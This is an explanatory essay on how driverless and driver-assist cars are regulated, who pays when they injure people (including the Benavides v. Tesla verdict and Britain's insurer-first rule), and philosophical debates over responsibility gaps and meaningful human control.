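The notices were meant to supply that record. When Assemblymember Ting's bill became law, his office said that enough data would let the DMV track safety better and adjust permits when necessary (Office of Assemblymember Ting, 2024). Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, compares the system to pollution permits. A power station that exceeds its limits gets a notice of violation, and the regulator can eventually shut it down.

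Counting notices as if they were points on a licence would be unfair, though. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the committee. A person driving 12,000 miles a year would need more than 5,000 years to cover that distance, and even a careful driver would get some tickets in that time. The DMV needs to compare offences with mileage, which companies now have to report. It should also look for the same mistake in different cars, because this points to a fault that the whole fleet may share.

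Under the old rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which was a weak threat because it was reluctant to do either. It took action against just two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise. In August 2023, after Cruise's cars had blocked emergency crews and frozen at junctions, the DMV negotiated a voluntary 50 percent cut in the fleet instead of taking the permit away. Cruise lost its driverless permit only after the October crash and the dispute over the video, and never got it back.

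The new rules let the DMV take smaller steps, such as reducing the number of cars, keeping them off certain roads, limiting their hours or requiring a human test driver on board. These restrictions are easier to use because they don't close the whole service, and the DMV can match them to the fault. For example, a company whose cars drive badly in heavy rain could lose permission to run them in heavy rain.

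Ahmed Banafa, an engineering professor at San Jose State University, argues that the rules will force companies to improve. State Senator Dave Cortese doubts that the rules will change much in the short term, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. He wants a limit on how many cars one remote operator can monitor at once.

The first major test came within months. Three Waymo robotaxis entered a construction closure on a motorway near Burlingame, and on November 10, 2026 a video showed another robotaxi trying to get past Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. The next day, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from every motorway in California, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways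 after construction zone incidents*.

The ban was much more forceful than a fine. It took the cars off the roads where they were endangering workers, and it hurt Waymo's business. Losing motorways could change the length and cost of rides compared with Uber or Lyft, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo also stopped motorway trips in its other markets, which the order didn't require. The company said the encounters on the Burlingame motorway had caused no injuries or collisions.

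The threat of sanctions had failed as a deterrent, though. The DMV said the November incidents came despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had made corrections following similar incidents in May. In Waymo's defence, it had nothing to gain from sending cars between traffic cones. Its software probably still couldn't handle some construction zones, and a bigger penalty wouldn't improve its ability to recognise cones.

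However, Waymo did choose when to return to the motorways after its recall in June, and a company that expects a statewide ban has a reason to test for longer first. The threat of losing a permit is most useful for decisions like that one. For parking in bus bays, where breaking the rule can save time and money, a fine could still work if it rose with each repeat offence across the fleet. Unlike a fine, the motorway ban also affects passengers, who had no part in the offence but may now spend 31 minutes on a trip that used to take 18.

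## Who pays when a driving decision causes injury?

If a robotaxi breaks a cyclist's leg, she has to bring a civil claim to recover her medical bills and lost wages, because a fine or a motorway ban doesn't compensate her. What she must prove depends on whom she claims against.

If a human was driving, the injured person can claim against the driver for negligence. She has to show that he drove less carefully than a reasonable driver would have, and that this caused her injury. A witness and a few photographs may be enough. If she blames the car, she can bring a product liability claim against the manufacturer, but she has to show that the car had a defect that caused her injury. In some countries she can also claim without proving either carelessness or a defect.

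| Claim | Who pays | What the victim has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent driving | Driver, usually through an insurer | The driver was careless, and this caused the injury |
| Defective design | Manufacturer | The design was unreasonably dangerous, and this caused the injury |
| Failure to warn | Manufacturer | The warnings were inadequate, and better ones would have prevented the injury |
| Keeper's liability, as in Germany | Keeper of the car | The car's operation caused the injury |
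| Insurer's liability, as in Britain | Insurer | The car caused the accident while driving itself |

Compulsory insurance doesn't remove the need to prove liability. Florida, for example, requires driverless cars to carry $1 million of liability cover, but Legal Reader points out that this leaves open who is accountable for a crash. A liability insurer ordinarily pays only what its customer owes, so an injured cyclist still has to show that the customer owes her compensation.

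### When the software works as designed

A defect is easy to recognise when a part such as a sensor stops working. A bad manoeuvre is harder to call a defect, because the software may have done exactly what its developer intended. In the invented cyclist example, an injury weight of 100,000 made the car squeeze past. The car could clip the cyclist's handlebar even though the sensors detected her, the planner added up the penalties correctly, and the car followed the path with the lowest total.

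She would have to argue that the design itself was defective. Florida courts use two tests for this, which Tesla (2025) summarised in a court motion. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and the product isn't reasonably safe without it.

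Few consumers have a settled expectation of how much room a planner should leave, so the cyclist would probably rely on the risk-utility test. She could propose an injury weight of 1,000,000 as her alternative design, which would have made the car cross the centre line and give her plenty of room. The company could reply that this weight would send its cars across centre lines thousands of times a day and cause other collisions. To answer that, she would need experts, simulations and access to the software, which is a lot for a claim over a broken leg. If a human had been driving, she would only have had to show that he passed too close. Her task would be harder still if a neural network chose the path, because there may be no single weight she could propose changing.

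Some legal scholars would therefore let the cyclist treat the software as a driver. The manufacturer would have to pay if its "computer driver" did something a careful human driver would not have done, much as a bakery has to pay when its delivery driver carelessly hits someone. The cyclist could then prove her case with the same witness and photographs.

A human driver with thirty clean years still has to pay if he carelessly hits a cyclist. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer shouldn't escape liability for an occasional mistake just because its cars crash less often than people do.

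A more serious objection is that a human standard can be too lenient. Waymo says its car hit the girl in Santa Monica at under 6 miles per hour, and that an attentive human would have hit her at about 14. If a software fault had delayed the braking and the car had hit her at 13, it would still have done better than the attentive human, but much worse than its equipment allowed. A claim for defective design could cover that case, so it seems better to add the computer-driver standard to product liability than to replace product liability with it.

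The standard also suits driverless cars better than supervised ones, in which the human and the software each do part of the driving. For supervised cars, the victim's claim against the manufacturer still depends on the design, as in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a poorly lit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, which limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road, but he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

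According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the two sides agreed that Autopilot stays engaged when the driver presses the accelerator as far as 20 percent, and that McGee never pressed it further. They disagreed about whether pressing it had switched off the automatic emergency braking.

About a minute before the crash, the car displayed a visual alert that the cruise control would not brake. The car then detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it didn't sound a warning or apply the emergency brakes. Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before the impact, with a visual alert to McGee but no stated reason.

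The table divides up the decisions that led to the crash.

| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| To use Autopilot on this road | McGee. Tesla's manual advised against it, but its software allowed it |
| To drive at 62 mph | McGee, with the accelerator |
| To steer straight on | Autopilot, according to the court's account. Tesla says McGee was driving, with his hands on the wheel |
| To look for the phone | McGee |
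| Not to brake for the stop sign | McGee, who knew that Autopilot didn't stop at signs |
| Not to warn him or brake for the Tahoe | Tesla, when it designed the system |

McGee admitted that he had been looking down and that watching for the stop sign was his job. But he also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

### What the jury could blame on Tesla

The driver had pressed the accelerator and dropped the phone, so the victims' lawyers had to point to Tesla's design choices. They argued that the car's design was defective in three ways and that Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings.

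Tesla chose to let drivers use Autopilot on roads like this one, although the manual said its steering was intended only for highways and limited-access roads. Tesla replied that more than 70 models with driver assistance were on sale in 2019, and that only the Cadillac CT6 restricted it to particular roads. Tesla considered Cadillac's system a different kind of product because it also let drivers take their hands off the wheel.

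The lawyers also criticised how Tesla kept drivers attentive. In three months, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", each of which locked him out of Autopilot for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On his last trip he had received one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another. Tesla had recorded all this but had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot. The lawyers said the car should have monitored his face with a camera. Tesla answered that only four cars did so at the time, and that its own system had detected his hands on the wheel throughout the final 20 seconds.

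The remaining complaint was that the car had detected the Tahoe and kept going. Tesla explained that the detection came from a "shadow mode", which collected data for future features and couldn't operate the brakes. It said that emergency braking in 2019 was designed to respond to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, and no car then on sale would have stopped. Braking for objects outside the lane would also have caused false alarms and put the car at risk of being hit from behind.

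The complaint about attention seems the strongest of the three. Tesla already had evidence that this driver ignored warnings, and it could have suspended him for longer with existing technology. The complaint about braking is weaker, because juries in Florida must consider the state of the art at the time the car was made.

It is harder to show that a better design would have prevented the crash. Mary Cummings, one of the victims' experts, conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot. Other drivers have run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. But she also said that the changes in Tesla's later recall would "probably" have got him suspended from Autopilot that day. A driver who has to steer may also be less likely to search the floor for a phone. Nobody can know what McGee would have done, but the victims only had to show that the design more likely than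 not contributed to the crash.

Judge Beth Bloom let the main design claims go to a jury. According to the defence law firm WSHB, she found that a reasonable jury could conclude that the system fell short of what consumers expect because drivers could activate it in conditions it wasn't designed for.

Who was suing probably also mattered. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial in which a jury cleared Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash where the driver had been drinking. Benavides Leon and Angulo were standing beside a parked car, and had not chosen Autopilot or ignored any warnings.

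### How $129 million became $243 million

In August 2025, the jury valued the harm at $129 million, with $70 million for Angulo and the rest for Benavides Leon's family. It held Tesla 33 percent responsible, so Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.57 million. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

| Part of the award | Amount |
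|---|---|
| Total compensation | $129 million |
| McGee's share, 67 percent | $86.43 million |
| Tesla's share, 33 percent | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | $242.57 million |

Tesla doesn't have to cover McGee's $86.43 million share. Because McGee had settled with the victims separately, they can collect only what he agreed to pay. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million. Without the punitive damages, refusing would have saved it more than $17 million before legal costs.

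More than four-fifths of Tesla's bill is therefore punitive damages, and much of the legal argument since the trial has concerned them. Florida law generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. Tesla wants the court to count only its own $42.57 million share of the compensation, which would cap punitive damages at about $128 million. If the court counts the full $129 million, the cap is $387 million, well above the punitive award. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages to $42.57 million, and that an earlier Florida decision, *Tesla v. Banner*, rules them out on facts like these.

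In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, filed a brief supporting Tesla on July 9. So did the attorneys general of three states, who want the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

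The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, argues that the verdict will discourage innovation. On this view, Tesla is being punished for leaving out extra safety features only because it offered one. The worry has some basis, since a carmaker that sold no driver assistance would never face such a claim. But a carmaker can reduce its risk by limiting where the feature works and suspending drivers who keep ignoring its warnings. If those limits are cheap, a company has little reason to give up a feature that customers will pay for.

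### Flooring the accelerator in Texas

McGee pressed the accelerator lightly enough to leave Autopilot engaged, but a driver in Katy, Texas, pressed his all the way down. On June 19, 2026, his Tesla Model 3 left a residential street with a speed limit of 30 miles per hour and crashed into a house at more than 70, killing a 76-year-old woman inside.

The driver of a Tesla that crashed into a Texas home had switched on FSD (Supervised), Tesla's Level 2 system. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports that he overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. The NTSB's findings are preliminary and do not yet establish the probable cause of the crash. Fortune (2026) took the override to suggest that the software was not to blame, and The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* went beyond these findings by reporting that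 the NTSB had blamed the driver.

Every driver knows that pressing the accelerator to the floor makes a car go faster, so the speed in Katy would normally be the driver's decision alone. But he told police that he had passed out. If that is true, he did not decide to press the pedal, and a negligence claim against him could fail unless he had reason to expect the blackout. The Next Web reports evidence against his account: his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", which suggests that he may have wanted to go faster.

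A lighter press on the accelerator is more ambiguous. It changes the speed, but the driver may reasonably think the car is still steering and watching for obstacles. On Card Sound Road, the car did keep steering. An override arguably returns a decision to the driver if the car stops making it and the driver knows that. By that standard, McGee clearly took over the speed. It is more doubtful that he knowingly took over braking for obstacles, since his notice of that change was a visual alert a minute earlier.

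Even if a driver completely overrides the system, a claim about its design is still possible. The dead woman's family is suing Tesla, alleging in part that the system failed to detect the end of the road and stop (Transport Topics, 2026). Tesla can answer that a car should obey its driver, who might need full power to avoid a lorry. That justifies obeying the pedal briefly on an open road, but it's a weaker reason to keep accelerating towards a house at more than twice the speed limit, if the car could have detected the house in time and reliably told the two situations apart. The family would need evidence of both abilities beyond the position of the pedal.

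### Britain's insurer pays first

In Great Britain, some victims can get compensation without proving that a driver was negligent or that the software was defective. Under section 2 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must compensate anyone injured in an accident that an insured automated car causes while driving itself on a road or in another public place. If the victim was partly at fault, the insurer can pay less. For example, a cyclist with losses of £100,000 who was 20 percent to blame because she rode without lights would get £80,000.

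The insurer pays the injured cyclist first, so she doesn't have to wait while the companies argue about the planner. It can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the developer or another driver. It still has to prove a defect or negligence, but it can pay for software experts much more easily than she can.

This route may not cover London's first robotaxis. On September 3, 2026, Uber began offering rides there in cars that use software from the British company Wayve, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The 2018 Act applies only when no individual is controlling the car or needs to monitor it. The law firm Anthony Gold suggests in *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) that these services probably fall outside the Act because the safety driver supervises the car, though this would depend on the driver's exact duties. The firm cites no court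 decision for this reading.

A cyclist hit by one of these cars might therefore have to prove that the safety driver was negligent or the product defective. If the software swerved too suddenly for anyone to intervene, the safety driver wasn't negligent, so the cyclist would have to prove that the design was defective, which is difficult. The safety driver is there to protect people like her, but his presence could make it harder for her to get compensation. Parliament could fix this by extending the insurer's duty to pay to supervised robotaxi trials.

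### The record a claim depends on

All these claims need a record of what the human and the software each did. A log showing only that Autopilot was on would have been almost useless after the crash on Card Sound Road, where McGee was controlling the speed while the car was still steering. Even with detailed data, the two sides disagreed six years later about whether the emergency braking had been available.

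| What an investigator has to establish | What the log should contain |
|---|---|
| Who or what chose the speed | The speed set, any cap, the pedal position, and the speed the software was requesting |
| Who or what chose the path | The software's steering commands and the driver's force on the wheel, recorded separately |
| Whether the car could have braked | Whether emergency braking was active, and what had switched it off if not |
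| What an override changed | The time, which functions stopped, and how the car told the driver |
| What the car had detected | The objects, and whether the program that detected them could operate the brakes |

Tesla's shadow mode shows why the last entry matters. The program that detected the Tahoe had no way to stop the car, but a list of detected objects could make it look as if the car had detected the Tahoe and chosen to hit it.

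The victims also need access to the crash data. According to Electrek (2025), McGee's car sent video and other data to Tesla within about three minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. According to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it didn't have access to two of the car's computers and believed the Florida Highway Patrol was holding them. Tesla later found that it did have the crash data.

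Electrek accuses Tesla of deliberately misleading the police and the victims. Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla's failure to produce the data was intentional, but ordered the company to reimburse related costs, according to The Spokesman-Review. Cummings, who was a witness for the victims and so is hardly neutral, said on a podcast that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. Tesla argues that the jury should never have heard about the dispute over the data.

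Drivers can also help protect the evidence. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises Tesla owners to make their insurer keep a wrecked car until they know what happened. This is good advice, but it wouldn't recover a file the car had already deleted. Regulators could require the car to keep its own copy of such files until an investigator releases them.

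The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the victim has made a plausible case. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A court can also presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely but the technology is too complex for her to prove it without excessive difficulty.

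These rules would help the cyclist a great deal if the company had lost the log or refused to hand it over. They would help her less if the company produced a perfect log showing that the planner worked as designed, because a court would still have to decide how much room the public is entitled to expect a car to leave a cyclist.

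## Can anyone be blamed for a decision that no person made?

Suppose a robotaxi squeezes past a cyclist, clips her handlebar and injures her. An insurer can compensate her without anyone having done wrong, but she may still want to know whose fault it was. She would blame a human driver who left her so little room. But the robotaxi's passenger had only asked to go to the station, and the engineers who trained its planner had never seen the street, and none of them chose to pass her there. A case like this may be a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person seems to meet the conditions for blame.

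### The argument for a gap

The term dates from Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which holds that a person is responsible for an act only if she knows the relevant facts, can decide freely and has alternatives to choose from. With ordinary machines, the operating manual usually settles who meets these conditions. By describing what the machine will do, it passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

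Machines that learn don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines an office lift that keeps adapting to the building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. Nobody programmed the lift to do this, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it because the lift had changed its own settings in use. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame anyone for the lift's behaviour.

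Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots*. He imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers can't answer for its choice, he argues, any more than parents can answer for children who have left home. The commander who launched it didn't determine its choice either. Putting the machine on trial would be pointless unless it could suffer from its punishment.

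Applied to the robotaxi, the combined argument is:

1. A person deserves blame for a harmful act only if she had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. The passenger chose a destination, not a manoeuvre.
3. The developer could not have foreseen this particular manoeuvre.
4. A car is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame.
5. So nobody deserves blame.

Matthias thinks people won't give up learning machines, so morality and law will have to deal with the responsibility gap. Sparrow concludes that it would be unethical to use weapons that create this gap, because someone must be answerable for every death in war. But he compares the autonomous weapons of 2007 to long-range artillery, whose users accept the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. He thinks the gap appears only with much more independent machines, so his argument is hard to apply to today's cars.

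### Does the developer have to foresee the particular crash?

The claim about the developer is the weakest part of the argument. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) gives the example of someone who chooses to use a machine that she knows is dangerous and behaves at random. She can't predict what it will do, but she is responsible for the harm it causes. A developer that gives injury a low weight is in much the same position. It can know that its cars will pass many cyclists too closely, even though it can't know which cyclist they will hit.

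Matthias argues in a footnote that statistical predictions don't help to answer the question of responsibility, because knowing that 97 percent of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't guarantee against errors. A statistic can't show who made a particular error, but people often deserve blame for imposing a risk. A drunk driver, for example, can be blamed even though he doesn't know whom he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone.

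Unlike most cars, Matthias's lift also keeps learning after it is sold. A developer can train a planner on recorded driving, fix its settings and test that exact version before releasing it. The tests won't reveal every mistake, but the company can't say that the car changed itself after leaving the factory.

The argument is stronger if the developer was careful. Suppose the company tested thoroughly and made the cyclist's clearance a hard limit, but the car misjudged her position because of a pattern of glare and shadow that nobody had thought of. A human driver who hit a cyclist in plain view would probably have been careless, but in this case nobody was. This leaves a real gap in accountability, though a much smaller one than in the original argument, which would excuse careless developers too.

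Having nobody to blame may be less alarming than it sounds. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. He accepts that nobody is to blame and that society should bear the loss. People already live with accidents that are nobody's fault, including some fatal ones on the road.

### Is the car acting alone?

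The claim about the passenger is true of a robotaxi but not of a supervised car, whose driver has agreed to watch the road and correct the software. Even for cars that need no supervision, the philosophers Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin have proposed holding users responsible as a group. According to Nyholm's summary, they argue that everyone who uses an automated car creates the same risk, and that the user whose car hits someone differs from the others only in luck, so all users should share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance.

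That would pay the cyclist's bills, but it wouldn't give her anyone to blame. John Danaher calls this a retribution gap, where people want to punish someone but no one is a suitable target. Wanting to punish someone is understandable, but it isn't evidence that anyone is guilty.

Nyholm describes automated driving as a collaboration in which humans start, supervise and manage what the car does, not as a car acting alone. He does so because the car can pursue a goal and follow rules within a limited domain, but only under an authority that can stop it or take over. On this view, to find out who is responsible, one should look at the humans who have authority in the collaboration.

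He contrasts two companies' responses to crashes in 2016. After one of Google's test cars hit a bus in February, the company admitted it bore "some responsibility" and promised to improve the software. After the fatal Autopilot crash near Williston in May, Tesla said that the customer was "always in control and responsible", but also promised to make its sensors better at detecting moving objects in strong sunlight. That promise is hard to reconcile with the statement, because if Tesla could correct the fault and the customer couldn't, Tesla had some of the control.

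de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies that many people may be involved in an automated car without any obvious collaboration among them. This seems right about robotaxis. The passenger has never met the person who labelled the training clips, or the engineer who chose a weight three years earlier, and they have no shared plan. Nyholm's account shows that people stand behind the car's decisions, but it doesn't always show which of them should answer for a particular one.

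A robotaxi company could settle in advance who is responsible for its fleet by asking an executive to accept that responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens propose a similar arrangement in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, where a person of high enough standing would accept "blank check" responsibility for what a military robot does. The executive's agreement would be meaningful if she could refuse to release the software, because she would then have controlled the decision to put the cars on the road. Blaming her would be as unfair as blaming the passenger if she had no power over the software.

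The remaining premise, that the car can't deserve blame, seems safe to accept, because no car on sale is close to being a moral person. Sparrow points out that a machine would have to be one, with its own claims on other people, for its suffering to matter enough to count as punishment.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, approach the problem as one of design. They want engineers to build systems for which someone can answer, so that investigators don't have to search for a culprit after the harm is done. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

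- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace what the system did back to at least one human involved in designing or operating it.

A person's presence is not enough to meet either condition. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is part of the process but may have too little information, or too few options, to control it. Naming a responsible person is also not enough for the tracing condition, which requires the system's actions to be traceable to "a proper moral understanding" on someone's part, in the wording quoted in *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians.

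According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, tracking depends on how closely the system's behaviour follows its controllers' reasons and changes with them. It doesn't require anyone to steer. A robotaxi that gives cyclists plenty of room because its developers care about cyclists could therefore be under better control than a supervised car whose driver holds the wheel but can't tell what the software will do next.

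| Person | Tracking: does the car respond to her reasons? | Tracing: can she answer for what it does? |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger in a robotaxi | It responds to her destination and her request to stop, but not to her opinion of how much room a cyclist needs | Seldom, since she knows neither the planner's weights nor its weak points |
| Driver of a supervised car | It does if she can easily correct it, and much less if it resists her steering or won't let her set the speed | Only if she knows what the system handles badly and has time to act |
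| Developer | It does if the weights, rules and training data produce the driving that people at the company would defend | She can if she understood the risks and had a say in accepting them |

Tracing requires only one suitable person, so a robotaxi can meet the condition even though its passenger controls almost nothing. A car can also meet the tracing condition without meeting the tracking condition. When Waymo's cars drove between cones towards road workers, they were not tracking anyone's reasons, because nobody at the company wanted them to do that. But investigators might be able to trace the cars' behaviour to a manager who knew that the software had trouble with roadworks and approved its release.

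The theory covers what companies should build more fully than whom to blame if they don't build it. But it suggests that if cars fail the tracing condition because nobody at the company can answer for how they drive, the people who released the cars anyway are to blame for that decision, which they made themselves.

### Scoring a path by people's reasons

The tracking condition doesn't say whose reasons should win when people disagree. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, make such disagreements visible by giving each candidate path a score:

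S = B × (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃)

Each F is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the path serves one person's reasons, averaged over every moment of the path. Each w is one person's weight, and the weights add up to 1. B is a balance factor that equals 1 when the weights are equal and falls to 0 if anyone's weight is 0.

The method was tested in a simulation of a car behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a road where overtaking is illegal. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants plenty of room and doesn't want a car behind her for long. The car can stay behind the cyclist or overtake with a small, medium or large gap.

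| Who has the most weight | Path with the highest score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (equal weights) | Overtake with a small gap |
| Driver | Overtake with a small gap |
| Cyclist | Overtake with a large gap |
| Policymaker | Stay behind |

Worryingly, equal weights favour the smallest gap, the manoeuvre most likely to frighten the cyclist. The scoring method probably explains part of this. If distances are in metres, a car one metre closer than the cyclist would like lowers her safety score for that moment by only 18 percent, because e⁻⁰·² is 0.82. A car one metre over the line lowers the policymaker's score by the same percentage. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that a police officer might see crossing the line as simply legal or illegal.

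The balance factor doesn't protect the cyclist either. It depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every path's score by the same number and can't change which path ranks first. A developer can still use it to notice that the weights are lopsided.

The method may be more useful for inspecting a car than for choosing its path. An investigator can start from the path the car took and work out which weights would have made it the best one. If a car repeatedly squeezes past cyclists, and only a very high weight on saving time would justify that, the company owes an explanation. The investigator could calculate these weights without seeing the car's source code, but they wouldn't prove what anyone at the company intended.

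### Feeling in control

A supervising driver can also feel more in control than she is. For *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 people aged 23 to 36 in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. Each drove a 1.4-kilometre stretch of rural road nine times, once manually and eight times with automated steering. The car's speed was fixed at 50 km/h, and participants could not use the pedals. They had to overtake slower vehicles in the face of oncoming traffic.

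On every automated drive, the software steered towards a motorcyclist without any warning, and the car would have hit him unless the driver intervened. The researchers compared two ways of dividing the steering:

- Under shared control, the driver and the software could both turn the wheel at the same time, and each felt as a force against the other.
- Under traded control, the software gave up the steering when the driver pushed hard enough, and gradually took it back about a second after she stopped.

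Shared control made driving safer in some respects. Drivers responded to the failure sooner, used less peak force and kept a longer time margin from the motorcyclist. They also intervened more often. But the researchers had to detect drivers' responses differently under each arrangement, which may explain some of the difference in reaction times.

After each automated drive, the participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, such as whether they had enough control. The researchers had predicted 15 links between these ratings and how people drove, and the data confirmed one. Drivers felt less understood by the car the more they and the software pushed against each other. The car was following a path recorded in advance, so it had no understanding of any driver.

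George and colleagues also found, contrary to what they expected, that drivers who reacted later tended to feel more in control. The researchers suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may give the driver a stronger sense of having done something. Whatever the cause, drivers' reports of feeling in control are poor evidence that they were in control.

Participants rated their responsibility highly under both arrangements, with no significant difference between the two. Before the drive, the researchers had told them that the system might fail and that they had to intervene when it did. George and colleagues conclude that this was enough to make people feel responsible, even for a system whose faults might have left them unable to meet that responsibility. The results are preliminary because the study had only 24 participants, mostly from one university, and used deliberately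 simple steering software. They suggest that a company can make drivers feel responsible just by telling them that they are.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026) summarises the idea as disproportionate blame. An operator who deserves some blame can therefore still be a moral crumple zone if she also takes her employer's or the manufacturer's share.

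Two questions help show whether this has happened: what could the operator have done with the time and information she had, and who decided how much she would have? The remote assistant in Austin who gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus could plausibly have been treated this way. Waymo had designed the exchange, so if it had blamed the whole incident on her, it would have used her as a crumple zone.

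George McGee, who was looking for his phone when his Tesla crashed on Card Sound Road, is a much weaker example. He could have avoided the crash by leaving the phone on the floor, which required no special skill or fast reflexes. The jury also held Tesla responsible for a third of the harm, so McGee did not take all the blame.

The best defence of drivers like McGee is that people are bad at supervising software. Drivers with little to do tend to pay less attention and react more slowly, and a company that sells such a system knows this. But boredom also tempts people to text on an empty road in an ordinary car, and they are still to blame for the crashes that follow. If automation excused inattention, drivers would have less reason to stay alert, and the people outside the car would be in more danger.

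So it was right to blame McGee for looking away, but it would have been wrong to blame only him, because Tesla had decided how the car would respond to a driver who kept looking away. Tesla's statement after the Williston crash came closer to creating a crumple zone. It described the customer as "always in control", which left out the company's own decision to let people use Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic.

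### Whom people blame

Experiments suggest that many people may blame the human operator for a crash even when the software shared control or limited her ability to intervene. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi cite two such studies, by Awad and colleagues (2020) and by Beckers and colleagues (2022). The title of the second paper describes such crashes as ones that drivers "cannot reasonably avoid".

Other studies complicate this pattern. Zhai and colleagues found in 2023 that people held humans less responsible as the level of automation rose, partly because the humans seemed to have less control. But in 2024 the same group found that people still assigned some responsibility to the occupants of fully automated cars, partly because people expected occupants to foresee possible harm. Li and colleagues found in 2016 that people held manufacturers and the government more responsible for a crash caused by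 an automated car than for one caused by a human driver.

Yamazoe and Yamaguchi surveyed 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, about self-driving ambulances whose crews would not need to touch the wheel or pedals. Each person chose the party they considered most responsible for a crash, once for ordinary driving and once for an emergency run.

| Party most responsible | Ordinary driving | Emergency driving |
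|---|---|---|
| Crew on board | 21 | 19 |
| Driving system or its manufacturer | 8 | 9 |
| Fire department | 5 | 6 |

More than half blamed the crew in both situations, though the crew wouldn't be driving and might be busy treating a patient. Thirty of the 34 chose the same party both times. The 18 who chose the crew both times gave it about 85 percent of the responsibility on average. But the staff trusted the ambulance less in an emergency and were more anxious about it.

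The respondents do the same job as the people they were judging, so they weren't outsiders looking for a scapegoat. They may have been expressing a professional ethic in which the crew is responsible for its ambulance, whoever or whatever is driving. One respondent saw the danger in that and wrote that they wouldn't use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash while the system was engaged.

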